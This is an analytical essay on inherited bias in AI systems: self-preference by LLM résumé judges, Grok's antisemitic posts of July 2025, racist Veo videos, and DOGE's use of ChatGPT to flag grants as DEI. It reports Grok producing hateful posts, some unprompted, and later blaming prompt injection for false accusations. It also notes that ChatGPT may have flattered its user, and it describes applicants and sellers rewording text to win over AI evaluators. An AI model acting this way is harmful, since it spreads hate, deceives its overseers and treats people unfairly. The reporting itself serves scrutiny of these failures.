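Xu and colleagues attribute the bias to self-recognition, a model's ability to identify text that it wrote. The idea comes from *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024). Panickssery, Bowman and Feng gave models extra training that changed how well the models recognized their own summaries, and found that self-preference rose with recognition. But Żatuchin cites two later studies that found no consistent self-recognition across ten models, and a model that can't recognize its own text can't favour it for that reason.

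Another explanation is that models favor their own writing because it is predictable to them. A language model assigns high probability to text that resembles what it would write, and Wataoka and colleagues found that models score high-probability text higher, whoever wrote it. Training determines which text a model assigns high probability.

Chae, Kim and colleagues tested both ideas in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026). Their models judged selections instead of freely written text, which removed differences in style. Self-preference largely disappeared once the researchers accounted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge. But labelling a selection as the judge's own changed its score, so apparent authorship can affect a model's judgement. The first result is evidence against familiarity in general as the cause of self-preference,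 but not against familiarity with a writing style, which is the more likely cause with résumés.

Some reported self-preference is good judgment or ordinary error. A strong model may pick its own answer because it is right. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026), by Roytburg and colleagues, therefore compares how often a judge picks its own wrong answer with how often it picks a similar model's wrong answer. According to Żatuchin, only about half of the reported cases passed this test. Żatuchin also cites *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), in which eight of 20 judges favoured their own text over equally good text and nine rated their own text lower.

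Whether any of this is inherited bias is debatable. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen et al., 2025) identifies the judge's post-training data and the style of the text as two influences on self-preference. Żatuchin reports that rewriting both answers in one style cut self-preference by a third to a half. The agreement between models from different companies also suggests a common source in training.

In *AI Hiring Tools May Favor Their Own Work, Smith Study Finds* (Robert H. Smith School of Business, 2026), Jiannan Xu argues that bias can come not only from human data but also "from the way AI models respond to one another". Pretraining on human text seems an odd source for a preference against human text, because the LiveCareer résumés that the models marked down are the sort of writing that is common on the web.

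Post-training is a more plausible source. If human raters reward polished and confident prose, a model will learn both to write it and to score it highly, and other companies' models will learn much the same. If so, models inherit their general preference for AI text mostly from people's ratings, while a model's extra preference for its own text is a smaller effect with no settled cause. None of these studies compared the same judge before and after post-training, which would be the obvious way to check.

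### Two ways to reduce the bias

Xu and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, they instructed the evaluator to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the résumé and to focus on the quality of the content. In the second, they took a majority vote among the evaluator and the two small Llama models, which had little self-preference.

| Adjusted bias against human summaries | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-V3 |
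|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 82% | 79% | 72% |
| Instruction | 61% | 30% | 60% |
| Majority vote | 30% | 23% | 29% |

According to the paper's abstract, simple interventions reduce the bias by more than 50%. The vote reduced it by 60% to 71%. The instruction, which a busy employer would be more likely to try, reduced it by 62% in Llama but by only 26% in GPT-4o and 17% in DeepSeek.

The vote may also lead to worse hires, even if it reduces self-preference. The experiment did not measure this, but the two small models can outvote the large one whenever they agree, and Castleman and colleagues found that larger, newer models were generally better at picking the more qualified candidate.

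Pagan and colleagues suggest choosing a less biased evaluator, but their ranking of evaluators changed with the task. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the most biased when given only letters and the least biased when also given the CVs, so an employer would have to test the exact setup it planned to use.

### Sellers and authors

Online sellers have the same incentive as applicants to write for a model once customers let AI agents shop for them. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) shows how a seller could automate this writing. The researchers gave a buying agent, such as Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1, a mock shop with eight products and recorded what it bought in 200 trials. They then gave a second model the shop's page and every product's market share, and asked it to rewrite one product's description to appeal to the buying agent without inventing features or adding irrelevant keywords.

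A seller may not need to target a particular agent. Żatuchin cites a study of web content in which 79% to 84% of the preference rules learned for Gemini, GPT and Claude were common to all three. Text that appeals to one agent will therefore often appeal to the others. But it may put people off, since those in Laurito's experiment mostly preferred the human-written descriptions.

Authors of scientific papers may benefit too, because some reviewers now use AI. *Justice in Judgment* (2025) cites an estimate that at least 15.8% of reviews for ICLR 2024, a major machine-learning conference, involved AI help. Borderline papers with such reviews were more likely to be accepted. *Style over Substance?* (2026) finds that a paper's wording can change the outcome of an AI review even when the research stays the same, and warns that authors could exploit this.

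The evidence that AI reviewers favour AI-written papers is mixed. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), AI reviewers scored AI-written papers above matched papers by people. Human experts then judged the 15 pairs with the largest score gaps and preferred the human paper 56.7% of the time and the AI paper 33.3%. With two judgments per pair, that is only 17 judgments against 10, so the experts may not have had a preference.

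*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) generated reviews of 540 real submissions to ICLR 2025, 60 of which showed signs of AI help. The AI reviews were more generous than the human ones, but the gap was no larger for the AI-assisted papers. People had presumably done most of the work on those papers, which may explain why the result differs from that of *LLM-REVal*. An author who only polishes a paper with AI can't count on a better review from an AI reviewer.

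### Who loses, and whether adapting is wrong

Applicants who write their own applications are most clearly at a disadvantage, whether they do so from principle, lack of confidence with the tools or lack of access. Pagan and colleagues worry about applicants who can't pay for a leading model and have to run a small one on a laptop. That scenario is a little unrealistic, since ChatGPT and Gemini have free versions, and running a model at home takes a decent computer and some skill. But free versions may offer weaker models, so ability to pay could still matter a little.

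The choice of writing tool is not a protected characteristic in discrimination law, as Pagan and colleagues note. A disparate impact claim might still be possible if, for example, older applicants used these tools less and a screening model gave them lower scores as a result.

Adapting to the evaluator is hard to condemn in itself. Applicants have always tailored their résumés to the reader, and some pay a coach to do it. An applicant who asks a model to reword true statements deceives nobody about their qualifications. Rewording can also protect some applicants from bias. For example, a speaker of African American English whose own writing would get a lower score can have a model rewrite it in the style that scores higher. The employer chose the evaluator and is in a much better position than any applicant to correct its bias.

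The stronger objection is that the practice harms other applicants and makes applications less useful. A shortlist has a fixed number of places, so an applicant who gains one through style displaces someone else. If everyone adapts, the advantage disappears and employers learn less from applications. Pagan and colleagues cite a study of Freelancer.com by Galdin and Silbert, which found that widespread AI writing made applications less informative and led employers to hire high-ability workers 19% less often.

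Pagan and colleagues consider deliberate gaming a modest risk because the ranking of models keeps changing. That is reasonable for the choice between models, but most of the larger models tested so far have preferred AI text to human text, and applicants need no special knowledge to exploit this. The results of a rewrite are still hard to predict. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) changed the wording or layout of made-up résumés without changing the qualifications. Small open models reversed 29% to 46% of their decisions about which of two candidates was better, and the changes did not always help the candidate.

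These studies are all experiments or simulations of screening, and none followed real applicants who chose a model to match an employer's. Such applicants would be hard to identify because their résumés would look much like those of people who only wanted AI's help with their writing. A strong candidate who loses a place to either kind of applicant will probably never learn the reason.

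## Users who draw racist and antisemitic content from Grok and video generators

Some users try to get offensive output from AI models for its own sake, or to show to an audience. An early case was Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. In less than 24 hours, users had baited it into racist and antisemitic posts, including praise for Hitler. Microsoft took it down and apologized.

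In its explanation of Tay's behavior, Microsoft blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" and admitted a "critical oversight" (quoted in Durusau, 2016, *“Not Understanding” was Tay’s Vulnerability?*). The company also said the challenge was as much social as technical, because AI systems feed off both good and bad interactions with people (quoted in MSPoweruser, *Here's how Tay went wrong, and what Microsoft is doing about it*). Tay's users probably supplied much of the hostility themselves, so Tay is a poor example of inherited bias, and GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, is a much better one.

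### GPT-3's link between Muslims and violence

In *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models*, Abid, Farooqi and Zou (2021) had GPT-3 complete a neutral sentence opening about two Muslims 100 times. Words associated with violence appeared in 66 of the completions, compared with about 15 when the opening was about Christians. In a separate analogy test, GPT-3 matched "Muslim" with "terrorist" 23% of the time and "Jewish" with "money" 5% of the time.

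The weapons and settings varied a lot, so GPT-3 was not just repeating a few headlines. Abid and colleagues conclude that it learned the association in pretraining. Their list of violent words included "shot", so they could have counted a harmless joke about drinks as violent, but they used the same list for every religion.

Adding a compliment about Muslims to the prompt reduced the share of violent texts to 46% on average across 50 positive adjectives, and to 20% with the six most effective ones. "Hard-working" helped more than "calm", apparently because it changed the subject. A user's wording therefore affects the output even when the model has a strong association, so a hostile user can presumably make the output more violent.

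Post-training weakened the association between Muslims and violence but did not remove it. *Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2023) found that InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on human ratings, produced few violent texts and showed only a weak anti-Muslim bias. Replacing the word "Muslim" with common Muslim names made violent texts several times as frequent, a result that resembles the covert bias in the dialect experiments. In ChatGPT, the bias against the word "Muslim" itself was much stronger than in InstructGPT. It was still weaker than in GPT-3, partly because the newer study defined violence more strictly.

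The direction of a bias can also depend on the task. According to *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), GPT-3.5 slightly favoured Muslim loan applicants over Christian, Jewish and Hindu ones. A model can apparently favour Muslims in a loan decision and still write violent stories about them.

### Grok's posts in July 2025

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Users of X, Musk's social network, can tag it in a post and get a public reply. In June 2025, Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised to change it. The main events of the following month were:

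| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 July | Musk announces that Grok has improved "significantly" |
| 6 July | Grok's published instructions now tell it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they are well substantiated |
| 7 July, about 11 pm Pacific time | A separate software update adds a set of old instructions |
| 8 July | Antisemitic posts spread, xAI deletes the line about political incorrectness, and at 3:13 pm it disables Grok's replies |
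| 9 July | A Turkish court blocks some of Grok's posts, and xAI releases a new model, Grok 4 |
| 11 July | xAI apologizes and publishes an explanation |

The best-known exchange began when a troll account named Cindy Steinberg insulted children who had died in floods at a Christian summer camp in Texas. Czopek (2025) recounts in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that Grok's posts linked surnames like Steinberg to "anti-white" activism and used a catchphrase from an antisemitic meme. When users asked what the phrase meant, Grok replied with stereotypes about Jews. Someone then asked which historical figure should deal with the supposed problem, and Grok named Hitler and endorsed camps in a further reply.

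NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that the founder of Gab, a platform popular with extremists, celebrated the posts, and that neo-Nazi accounts goaded Grok into recommending a second Holocaust. Grok also adopted the name MechaHitler, from a 1992 video game. Sixteen members of Congress later wrote to Musk that Grok had repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour, according to *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), from Senator Hickenlooper's office.

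xAI blamed the 7 July update, which was live for 16 hours. The company tested the added instructions by removing or changing parts of them, and found three that mattered. One told Grok to be blunt and not to fear offending people who are politically correct, another to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep things engaging. xAI found that together they made Grok put engagement above its usual values and follow the lead of earlier posts in a thread, even hateful ones.

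xAI insisted that the underlying language model was not the cause. It deleted the added instructions and then tested the system on simulated versions of the threads that had gone wrong.

### Training data, instructions or provocation

The timing supports xAI's view that instructions set off the episode, since the worst posts appeared within hours of the update. xAI also says that no other service using its models was affected. The blogger thezvi noted in *No, Grok, No* that all reports concerned the public account and that the private version of Grok seemed normal. If both used the same model, the difference must come from their instructions or from the posts that the public version was reading.

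But xAI was investigating itself, and its statement describes the experiments without giving their results. Blaming leftover code is also less embarrassing than blaming a deliberate change, and there had been a deliberate change. NBC News' *Grok, Elon Musk's AI chatbot, seems to get right-wing update* describes a shift in Grok's answers about Jewish people in Hollywood after Musk's announcement. The shift apparently came before the faulty update went live, so the update's 16 hours can't explain it.

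*The New York Times* tested Grok's politics under successive versions of its published instructions. According to The Decoder's summary of the results, xAI's changes had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions by 11 July, mostly those on government and the economy. Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. Instructions can change a model's answers quickly, but they don't replace everything it learned in training. They can also distort output in other directions, as Google found with Gemini's historical images.

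Several observers doubted that a few lines of text could have caused this alone. In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, Solomon Messing, a researcher at New York University, said a change in training was a likelier cause than the published line about political incorrectness. He was speaking before xAI disclosed the other instructions, so part of his objection is out of date. But thezvi's related point, that adding the published line to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would not have produced anything similar, still seems right and suggests that Grok's post-training was unusually weak. Messing would also have expected a separate model to screen replies for hate speech. Grok's account announced only after the posts spread that xAI had acted to ban hate speech before Grok posted, so any earlier screening was evidently inadequate.

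Training data must have contributed too, since none of the three instructions mentions Jews or Hitler. Grok could continue an antisemitic thread fluently because it had learned the patterns of such threads. Its training data included posts from X, but xAI has not published that data, so outsiders cannot tell whether it contained more hatred than other companies' data. Read's *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?* mentions speculation that xAI had trained Grok on replies to Musk's request for "divisive facts". Musk did say that the replies would be used for training, and many were false, but there is no good evidence that they caused the July posts.

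Some of the material came from live data instead, such as the thread Grok was replying to. A related problem arose a week later from a web search. According to xAI, as Willison (2025) relays, Grok 4 had no surname, so when someone asked for one it searched the web and found the MechaHitler meme, which came from the scandal over its predecessor's output.

Musk said this happened because Grok was "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate. This is partly true, since neo-Nazis did set out to provoke it. Thezvi also warns that a post to Grok can contain invisible instructions, so a screenshot may not show everything the user did. But Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that some of the Nazi references appeared without any prompting. People had also been trying to provoke Grok long before July, so provocation alone doesn't explain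 why their attempts suddenly worked so well.

Of the possible triggers, the evidence is therefore strongest for xAI's instructions to Grok. Training supplied the stereotypes, and users steered Grok toward the worst of them. In an earlier incident, in May 2025, Grok inserted remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa into answers about baseball and taxes without any provocation from users. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to Grok's instructions.

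### How often it happens, and how governments reacted

Users who try to get hateful or offensive content from current models still sometimes succeed, even when the models refuse direct requests. The best record of how often this happens in public is *@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026), which collected about 1.1 million X posts from conversations involving Grok between March and early October 2025. An automated detector flagged 366 of Grok's replies, or 0.09%, most often for obscene language, and users had usually provoked the flagged replies.

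The true rate is probably higher, because the detector recorded no attacks on anyone's identity even though the period includes 8 July. Migliarini and colleagues acknowledge that moderators may have removed the worst posts before the team collected its data. The detector may also fail to flag coded catchphrases as hateful. The figure is useful evidence about ordinary days, when offensive replies seem to be rare.

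Changing Grok's instructions did not stop it from posting harmful content. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that xAI called the July episode an isolated incident. But IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) reports that in August 2026, Grok posted false accusations against Musk and a call for assassination. Those posts were not racist. Grok attributed them to prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions contained in text it reads, but chatbots' explanations of their own faults are unreliable.

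In July 2025, Turkey censored Grok for reasons other than antisemitism. A court in Ankara blocked some of its posts for insulting President Erdoğan, the republic's founder Atatürk and religious values, according to Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025). The order covered about 50 posts and made Turkey the first country to censor Grok officially, according to Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025). In September, a court ordered a block on the whole account, citing national security, but nobody had yet enforced it when Nazli wrote *Turkey blocks access to Grok’s X account* (2025). A government can use the same scandal to suppress criticism of its leader.

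Poland's digital minister promised to report Grok to the European Commission, according to Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*. The Commission opened an investigation of X over Grok in January 2026, but Bellissens (2026) reports in *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* that it concerned nude images of women and children, which users had been producing in large numbers.

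The American lawmakers, who came from both parties, asked whether xAI limited antisemitic material in its training data, what tests it ran before an update, and whether those tests had shown any warning signs in July. The answers would help distinguish bias in the model from the effects of a careless change to its instructions.

### Racist videos made with Veo 3 and Sora

In May 2025, Google released Veo 3, which turns a written request into a short video with sound. Within weeks, racist videos that appeared to come from it were popular on TikTok. Media Matters, a progressive watchdog that monitors US media, published the main investigation, *Racist AI-generated videos are the newest slop*. It inferred that the videos were made with Veo from Veo labels, captions, and clips that never ran longer than Veo's eight-second limit.

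| What the video showed | Views |
|---|---|
| Two white police officers, one of whom shoots on seeing a Black person | 14.2 million |
| A monkey, standing in for a Black driver, fleeing a police chase | 5.3 million |
| A monkey in a wig talking about an arrest warrant | 4 million |
| A South Asian man running from soap and a shower | 1.2 million |
| A prisoner in a Nazi camp filming a cheerful video diary | 1 million |
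| An Asian restaurant worker offering dog and cat meat | 206,900 |
| A rioter waving a Mexican flag and not wanting deportation | 45,500 |

Most of the videos Media Matters found were about Black people and relied on old stereotypes about crime, absent fathers, watermelon and fried chicken. One showed Orthodox Jewish men chasing a piece of gold. The investigators picked these videos because they were racist, so the sample doesn't show what share of Veo's output is racist. View counts also overstate reach, since TikTok plays videos automatically and can count one person several times.

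The makers' motives are harder to document than the videos. Many of the videos were meant as abuse, and commenters plainly enjoyed the insult. Some makers wanted political influence. The OECD's *AI-Generated Videos Used to Spread Racist Narratives in Europe* (2025) describes far-right figures who spread racist messages and conspiracy theories through AI videos that drew millions of views. The entry comes from a database of machine-written summaries, so it is better evidence that this happened than of how much effect it had.

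Money is a plausible motive too, because popular accounts can sell advertising or goods. But in 2025, TikTok's main program for paying creators required videos longer than a minute, so a single eight-second clip would have earned little directly. No one has shown how much the makers of these videos earned.

TikTok's rules already prohibited content that dehumanizes racial groups, and Google's rules for its AI tools prohibit hate speech, but the videos still reached a large audience. TikTok said it had removed the accounts that Media Matters cited, many of them before the report appeared. In October 2025, users made degrading videos of Martin Luther King Jr. with OpenAI's video generator, Sora, and OpenAI paused depictions of him after his estate complained. A ban on one person's likeness is easy to enforce, but it doesn't address stereotypes of people who have no estate to object on their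 behalf.

### Who supplied the stereotype

Some captions presented the racism as the model's own opinion. One implied that the user had only asked an AI what a typical flight on a budget airline was like, and the video showed monkeys climbing over the seats. A commenter joked that even AI was tired of Black people, and the comment got more than 2,000 likes. If the caption were true, the video would reflect a very crude bias inherited from training data.

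The AI probably did not come up with this content on its own. Nobody can check, because the users did not publish their full requests, but the videos contain specific jokes, scripted lines and props that a neutral request would be unlikely to produce. The simplest explanation is that the user asked for monkeys. Crediting the AI is then similar to masking in hiring, because it lets someone express a prejudice while pretending that a neutral machine produced it.

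The model may still have contributed details such as a character's clothes or accent. Video generators can have biases of their own, as the caste bias that *MIT Technology Review* found in Sora suggests. Researchers could measure this with paired tests of ordinary scenes, counting the stereotypes that appear unprompted. They can't measure it from the viral videos, because the makers chose what to request and which results to post.

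Grok's users often asked leading questions, but many did not include the antisemitic answer in the question, and Grok wrote some antisemitic posts without being prompted. The model added the stereotype in those cases, whereas Veo mostly seems to have generated what its users described.

### Whether the user alone is to blame

Users' intentions only partly explain this content. Racists made cartoons and films long before AI, and someone who spends an evening getting a chatbot to praise Hitler knows what they want. Blaming the model for the Veo videos is somewhat like blaming a word processor for a hateful letter. But the comparison fails for Grok's unprompted posts, and it fits badly where a company instructed its chatbot to match the user's tone.

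A better reply for the videos is that generators make them much easier to produce in large numbers. An animated scene with voices used to take skill, equipment and days of work, which limited how many people would make one. Now a user can type a request, discard the failures and post the clip that gets the strongest reaction. A provider that makes production this easy has some duty to anticipate the obvious uses, whoever is legally responsible for the content users elicit.

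But more output does not necessarily mean more influence. Migliarini and colleagues found that Grok's posts drew about 8% fewer likes and 38% fewer replies than posts by people in the same conversation. Users often asked Grok to settle political arguments, so a hateful answer may carry some authority, but on most days few people engaged with what it wrote. The July posts reached a wide audience largely because people shared screenshots of them, some with approval but many more in alarm. The videos' 14.2 million views are good evidence that TikTok's recommendations and users spread racist material widely. Nobody has measured whether viewers thought worse of Black people afterwards, or whether they saw more racist content than they would have without AI videos.

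## Officials who used ChatGPT to choose which humanities grants to cancel

In March 2025, two US government employees asked ChatGPT for short reasons for cancelling humanities grants.

The grants came from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that pays for research, archives, museums and documentaries. In early April 2025, the government cancelled more than 1,400 of them, worth over $100 million. Three scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and seven grantees sued. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, Judge McMahon (2026) reconstructed the events from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony. On 7 May she ruled for the grantees without a trial, because she saw no real dispute about the facts.

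### From a staff review to mass cancellation

In January 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). The order did not define the term, as the American Council of Learned Societies' *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) points out. Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) rated each grant awarded since President Biden took office high, medium, low or "N/A" for its connection to DEI and related subjects.

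The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House body that Trump had created to cut spending, then took over. Two of its staff, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met the NEH's leaders on 12 March. Neither had previously worked in government, managed grants or judged scholarship. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for a list of "Detection Codes", including "BIPOC", "tribal", "immigrants", "gay" and "melting pot", and sorted grants under the headings "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

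Fox next looked for more grants to cancel among those that NEH staff had rated "N/A". He gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to respond factually in under 120 characters, starting with "Yes" or "No" followed by a brief explanation. Fox did not define DEI, and he testified that he did not know how ChatGPT understood it. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

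Fox copied the answers into a column headed "DEI Rationale", combined them with the staff ratings, and sent the resulting lists to Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chair. McDonald did not know that ChatGPT had written the reasons. On 1 April, he told Fox that grants should continue if the stated reason showed no DEI component, but added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected the recommendation. DOGE staff then wrote the termination notices, typed McDonald's name at the bottom, and sent them out over three days.

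About 1,477 grants were on the lists to cancel, and only about 40 from the Biden years survived, many of them archival projects such as the papers of George Washington. McMahon counts 1,057 cancelled grants that DOGE had marked as DEI. Roughly 400 others therefore lost their funding without that label, because they dated from the Biden administration and did not fit the new administration's priorities. A "No" from ChatGPT did little to protect a grant. DOGE took most of its stated reasons from ChatGPT's answers, but it might well have cancelled nearly as many grants without them.

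### What ChatGPT counted as DEI

These are some of the projects for which ChatGPT answered "Yes":

| Project | ChatGPT's reason |
|---|---|
| A documentary on the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black people during Reconstruction | It explored an event that affected Black civil rights |
| A documentary on Jewish women's slave labour in the Holocaust | It dealt with gender-based violence and amplified marginalized voices |
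| Discussions of Chinese American veterans' experiences | It recognized the veterans' contributions |
| A history of how the plastics industry changed city building codes | The industry had influenced city officials |
| The restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany | It celebrated Dutch colonial architecture and culture |
| The digitization of old Boston Pops concert broadcasts | It shared valuable cultural heritage |
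| A whaling museum's new pavilion | It aimed to create an inclusive experience |

ChatGPT's answers about the massacre, the Holocaust and the Chinese American veterans fit a recognizable definition of DEI, in which any work about a minority or about women counts. No one has identified a definition that explains its answers about plastics and the Boston Pops. Its explanation for the plastics project ended with the tag "#DEI".

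Another grant paid for veterans and other people in West Texas to discuss war literature, and ChatGPT answered "No" because "This initiative focuses on veterans." McMahon treats the difference between this answer and the one for the Chinese American veterans' project as plain racial discrimination. The comparison is weaker than a paired test because the two descriptions differed in more than ethnicity. The Chinese American project's stated aim of recognizing people's contributions may also have affected the answer.

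### Viewpoint, race and lack of authority

McMahon found the cancellations unlawful on three grounds, the first of which was freedom of speech. The US government may choose its own message, but when it funds other people's speech it generally may not punish a viewpoint it dislikes. McMahon held that NEH grants fund other people's speech because Congress created the agency to encourage free inquiry, grantees keep the copyright in their work, and the NEH's terms have them state that their views are not necessarily the agency's. She called the cancellations "a textbook example of unconstitutional viewpoint discrimination". She also held that targeting grants for their association with the Biden administration was unconstitutional.

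Many of the labels were absurd, but this made no legal difference. The officials cancelled the Boston Pops grant because they thought it expressed a disfavoured idea, and the First Amendment prohibits this even when the officials are mistaken. McMahon could therefore also decide the case for all the grantees together, without asking which projects really concerned DEI.

The second ground was equal protection, the constitutional rule against unjustified discrimination by the government. Courts allow official classifications by race only if they are narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few pass that test. McMahon found hundreds of instances in which ChatGPT's only reason was race, sex or another protected trait. Fox defended some of these answers under oath. When asked why a film about an event in Black civil rights would be DEI, he replied, "It's focused on a singular race."

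The equal protection part of the ruling is probably easier to attack than the part on speech. Equal protection usually concerns how the government treats people, but these labels described what projects were about, and historians of any race could hold a grant to study Black history or Roman law. McMahon spends little time on this distinction. She would presumably answer that withdrawing money because a project is about Black history is itself a racial classification, whatever the historian's race.

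The third ground was that DOGE had no legal power to cancel the grants. Congress gave authority over NEH funding to the NEH's chair, who must consider the advice of a council before approving applications. In another case, the government had told the Supreme Court that DOGE's authority was "purely advisory". McDonald testified that he had made the final decisions, but McMahon found this impossible to reconcile with McDonald's email and with DOGE's refusal to follow his advice. This ground does not depend on the use of ChatGPT, and would apply even if Fox had read every application in full.

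### The argument that the classification was ChatGPT's

According to McMahon, the government suggested that ChatGPT, not the government, was responsible for any classification by viewpoint. She compared this to the comedian Flip Wilson's character Geraldine, who explained her misbehaviour by saying the devil made her do it. She added that lawyers who file briefs with citations invented by AI could offer the same excuse, but that most have sensibly chosen not to.

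The judge reasoned that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument" because DOGE chose the tool, wrote the question, decided that a connection to DEI would count against a grant, and then adopted the answers. Fox called the answers an "intermediary step", but neither he nor the government could name one case in which he had read ChatGPT's reason, disagreed with it and kept the grant. He also told the court that he agreed with several of the answers. Once officials adopt such classifications in an official decision, the judge wrote, "those classifications are the Government's own for constitutional purposes".

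The government's argument may have been more reasonable than the comparison with Geraldine implies. In the passages of its brief that McMahon quotes, the government says that Fox used ChatGPT only to bring out the context of a grant and to "inform" the DEI rationale, which sounds more like a claim that people made the decisions with some help from software. But that claim doesn't excuse the government either, because Fox and Cavanaugh either made the classifications themselves with ChatGPT's help or adopted ChatGPT's classifications without leaving any record of a review.

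McMahon also faulted Fox for doing nothing to ensure that ChatGPT's idea of DEI would not discriminate by race. Telling ChatGPT not to discriminate might have changed the wording of its reasons, but it could hardly have made the exercise lawful, since the aim was still to find grants with a disfavoured viewpoint. The hiring audits also showed that such instructions don't reliably remove a model's bias.

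### Whether this exploited an inherited bias

Fox chose to look for DEI but did not define it, so ChatGPT's answers depended on what the model had learned to associate with the term. It presumably learned these associations from its training text, where "DEI" often appears near words such as "inclusive", "marginalized" and "heritage", and near the names of minority groups. Grant descriptions often use the same words, partly because Congress told the NEH to support work on the country's diverse heritage.

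But the wording of the question could explain much of the result without any bias in the model. Almost any humanities project has some connection to culture or identity, so a person who took the words "at all" literally might have said "Yes" nearly as often as ChatGPT did. The 120-character limit also left little room to say that a connection was trivial.

McMahon also thinks it would not be surprising if ChatGPT had inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants, and had supplied them to please him. Chatbots tend to agree with their users, and post-training is a likely source of that tendency. But nobody tested this explanation in the case, and ChatGPT sometimes answered "No". McMahon does not discuss whether Fox asked about many grants in one conversation or started a new one each time, which would also matter.

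Researchers could separate these explanations by repeating Fox's procedure with one change at a time:

| Change | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Name a different group, or none, in the same description | Whether the model connects DEI with particular groups |
| Ask whether DEI is the project's main purpose | How much the words "relate at all" widened the net |
| Add a written definition of DEI | How much depended on the model's own concept |
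| Ask about each grant in a new conversation | Whether earlier requests affected later answers |
| Repeat the identical request several times | How much was chance |

The material for such a study is public. The American Council of Learned Societies' *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding* (2026) links to two spreadsheets from the case, one with the DEI ratings and one with DOGE's review. Counting how often ChatGPT answered "Yes" for each kind of subject would give much better evidence than the memorable examples in the ruling. The experiment would be harder to reproduce, because ChatGPT no longer runs on the models of March 2025.

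NEH staff had looked at the same grants and given an "N/A" to many that ChatGPT then connected with DEI. This suggests that ChatGPT's concept of DEI, or the one in Fox's question, was much broader than that of people who knew the field. But the staff knew that a high rating could cost a grantee money, so some may have given low ratings to protect grantees.

On the present evidence, this is at most a partial case of exploiting an inherited bias. Fox deliberately used ChatGPT to find grounds for cancellation, and he accepted answers that singled out Black, Jewish and Asian American subjects. But he did not know it would single them out when he chose it, since by his own account he had no idea how it understood DEI. His list of search terms is better evidence of where the discrimination came from, because he wrote it himself, without a model choosing the groups, and it already included many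 of the same ones.

### An open aim and a hidden method

The case only partly resembles masking, in which an employer, for example, hides discrimination, because DOGE was open about its general aim. Its spreadsheets had a column headed "Yes / No DEI?", and in May 2025 it announced on X that future NEH grants would go to "non-DEI, pro-America causes".

The officials were much less open about how they had applied that aim. McDonald did not learn where the reasons came from. In the termination notice that McMahon reproduces, the agency told grantees that it was redirecting its money in line with the President's agenda, and did not mention DEI or ChatGPT. When the case began, the government gave the court 27 documents as its complete record of the decision, and none mentioned keyword searches or AI. McMahon ordered a fuller search, which produced about 3,700 more documents. Some messages on Signal,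 an encrypted messaging app, had been set to delete automatically. She declined to impose sanctions over this because the grantees could win without the messages and had not proved that anyone deleted them to obstruct the case.

The attempt to blame ChatGPT came only afterwards, in court. Masking normally requires setting up a neutral-looking process in advance, so this was more of an improvised excuse. It also failed because Fox had asked ChatGPT to explain each answer, which left the officials with a written list of hundreds of reasons that named protected groups. A résumé-screening model, by contrast, may return only a score, which does not mention race even if race affected it.

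Courts may find similar cases harder to catch. If officials asked only for a score from 1 to 10, they would leave less evidence, and grantees would need statistics or a paired test to show what influenced the scores. Even when a model explains its answers, the explanations may not reveal its bias, as Claude's did not in Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiment.

### The government's case and the appeals

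The government did not deny that it cancelled grants because it thought they related to DEI, but argued that it was entitled to do so. It said that voters had elected a president who opposed such spending, that his orders told agencies to end it, and that the Supreme Court has held that the government need not pay for every kind of speech. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), for example, the Court allowed rules that kept abortion out of a federally funded family-planning programme. On equal protection, the government denied classifying anyone by a protected trait and said that it was promoting merit and cutting waste.

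McMahon accepts that a new administration may prefer different projects in future, within the limits of the law that created the NEH. But in *Rust*, Congress had written the restriction and the authorized official had applied it. Congress never barred the NEH from funding work on minorities, and it told the agency to support work on minority and tribal cultures and to pay particular regard to institutions that had traditionally been underrepresented. No evidence supported the claims about merit and waste, since DOGE never compared the merit of any two projects.

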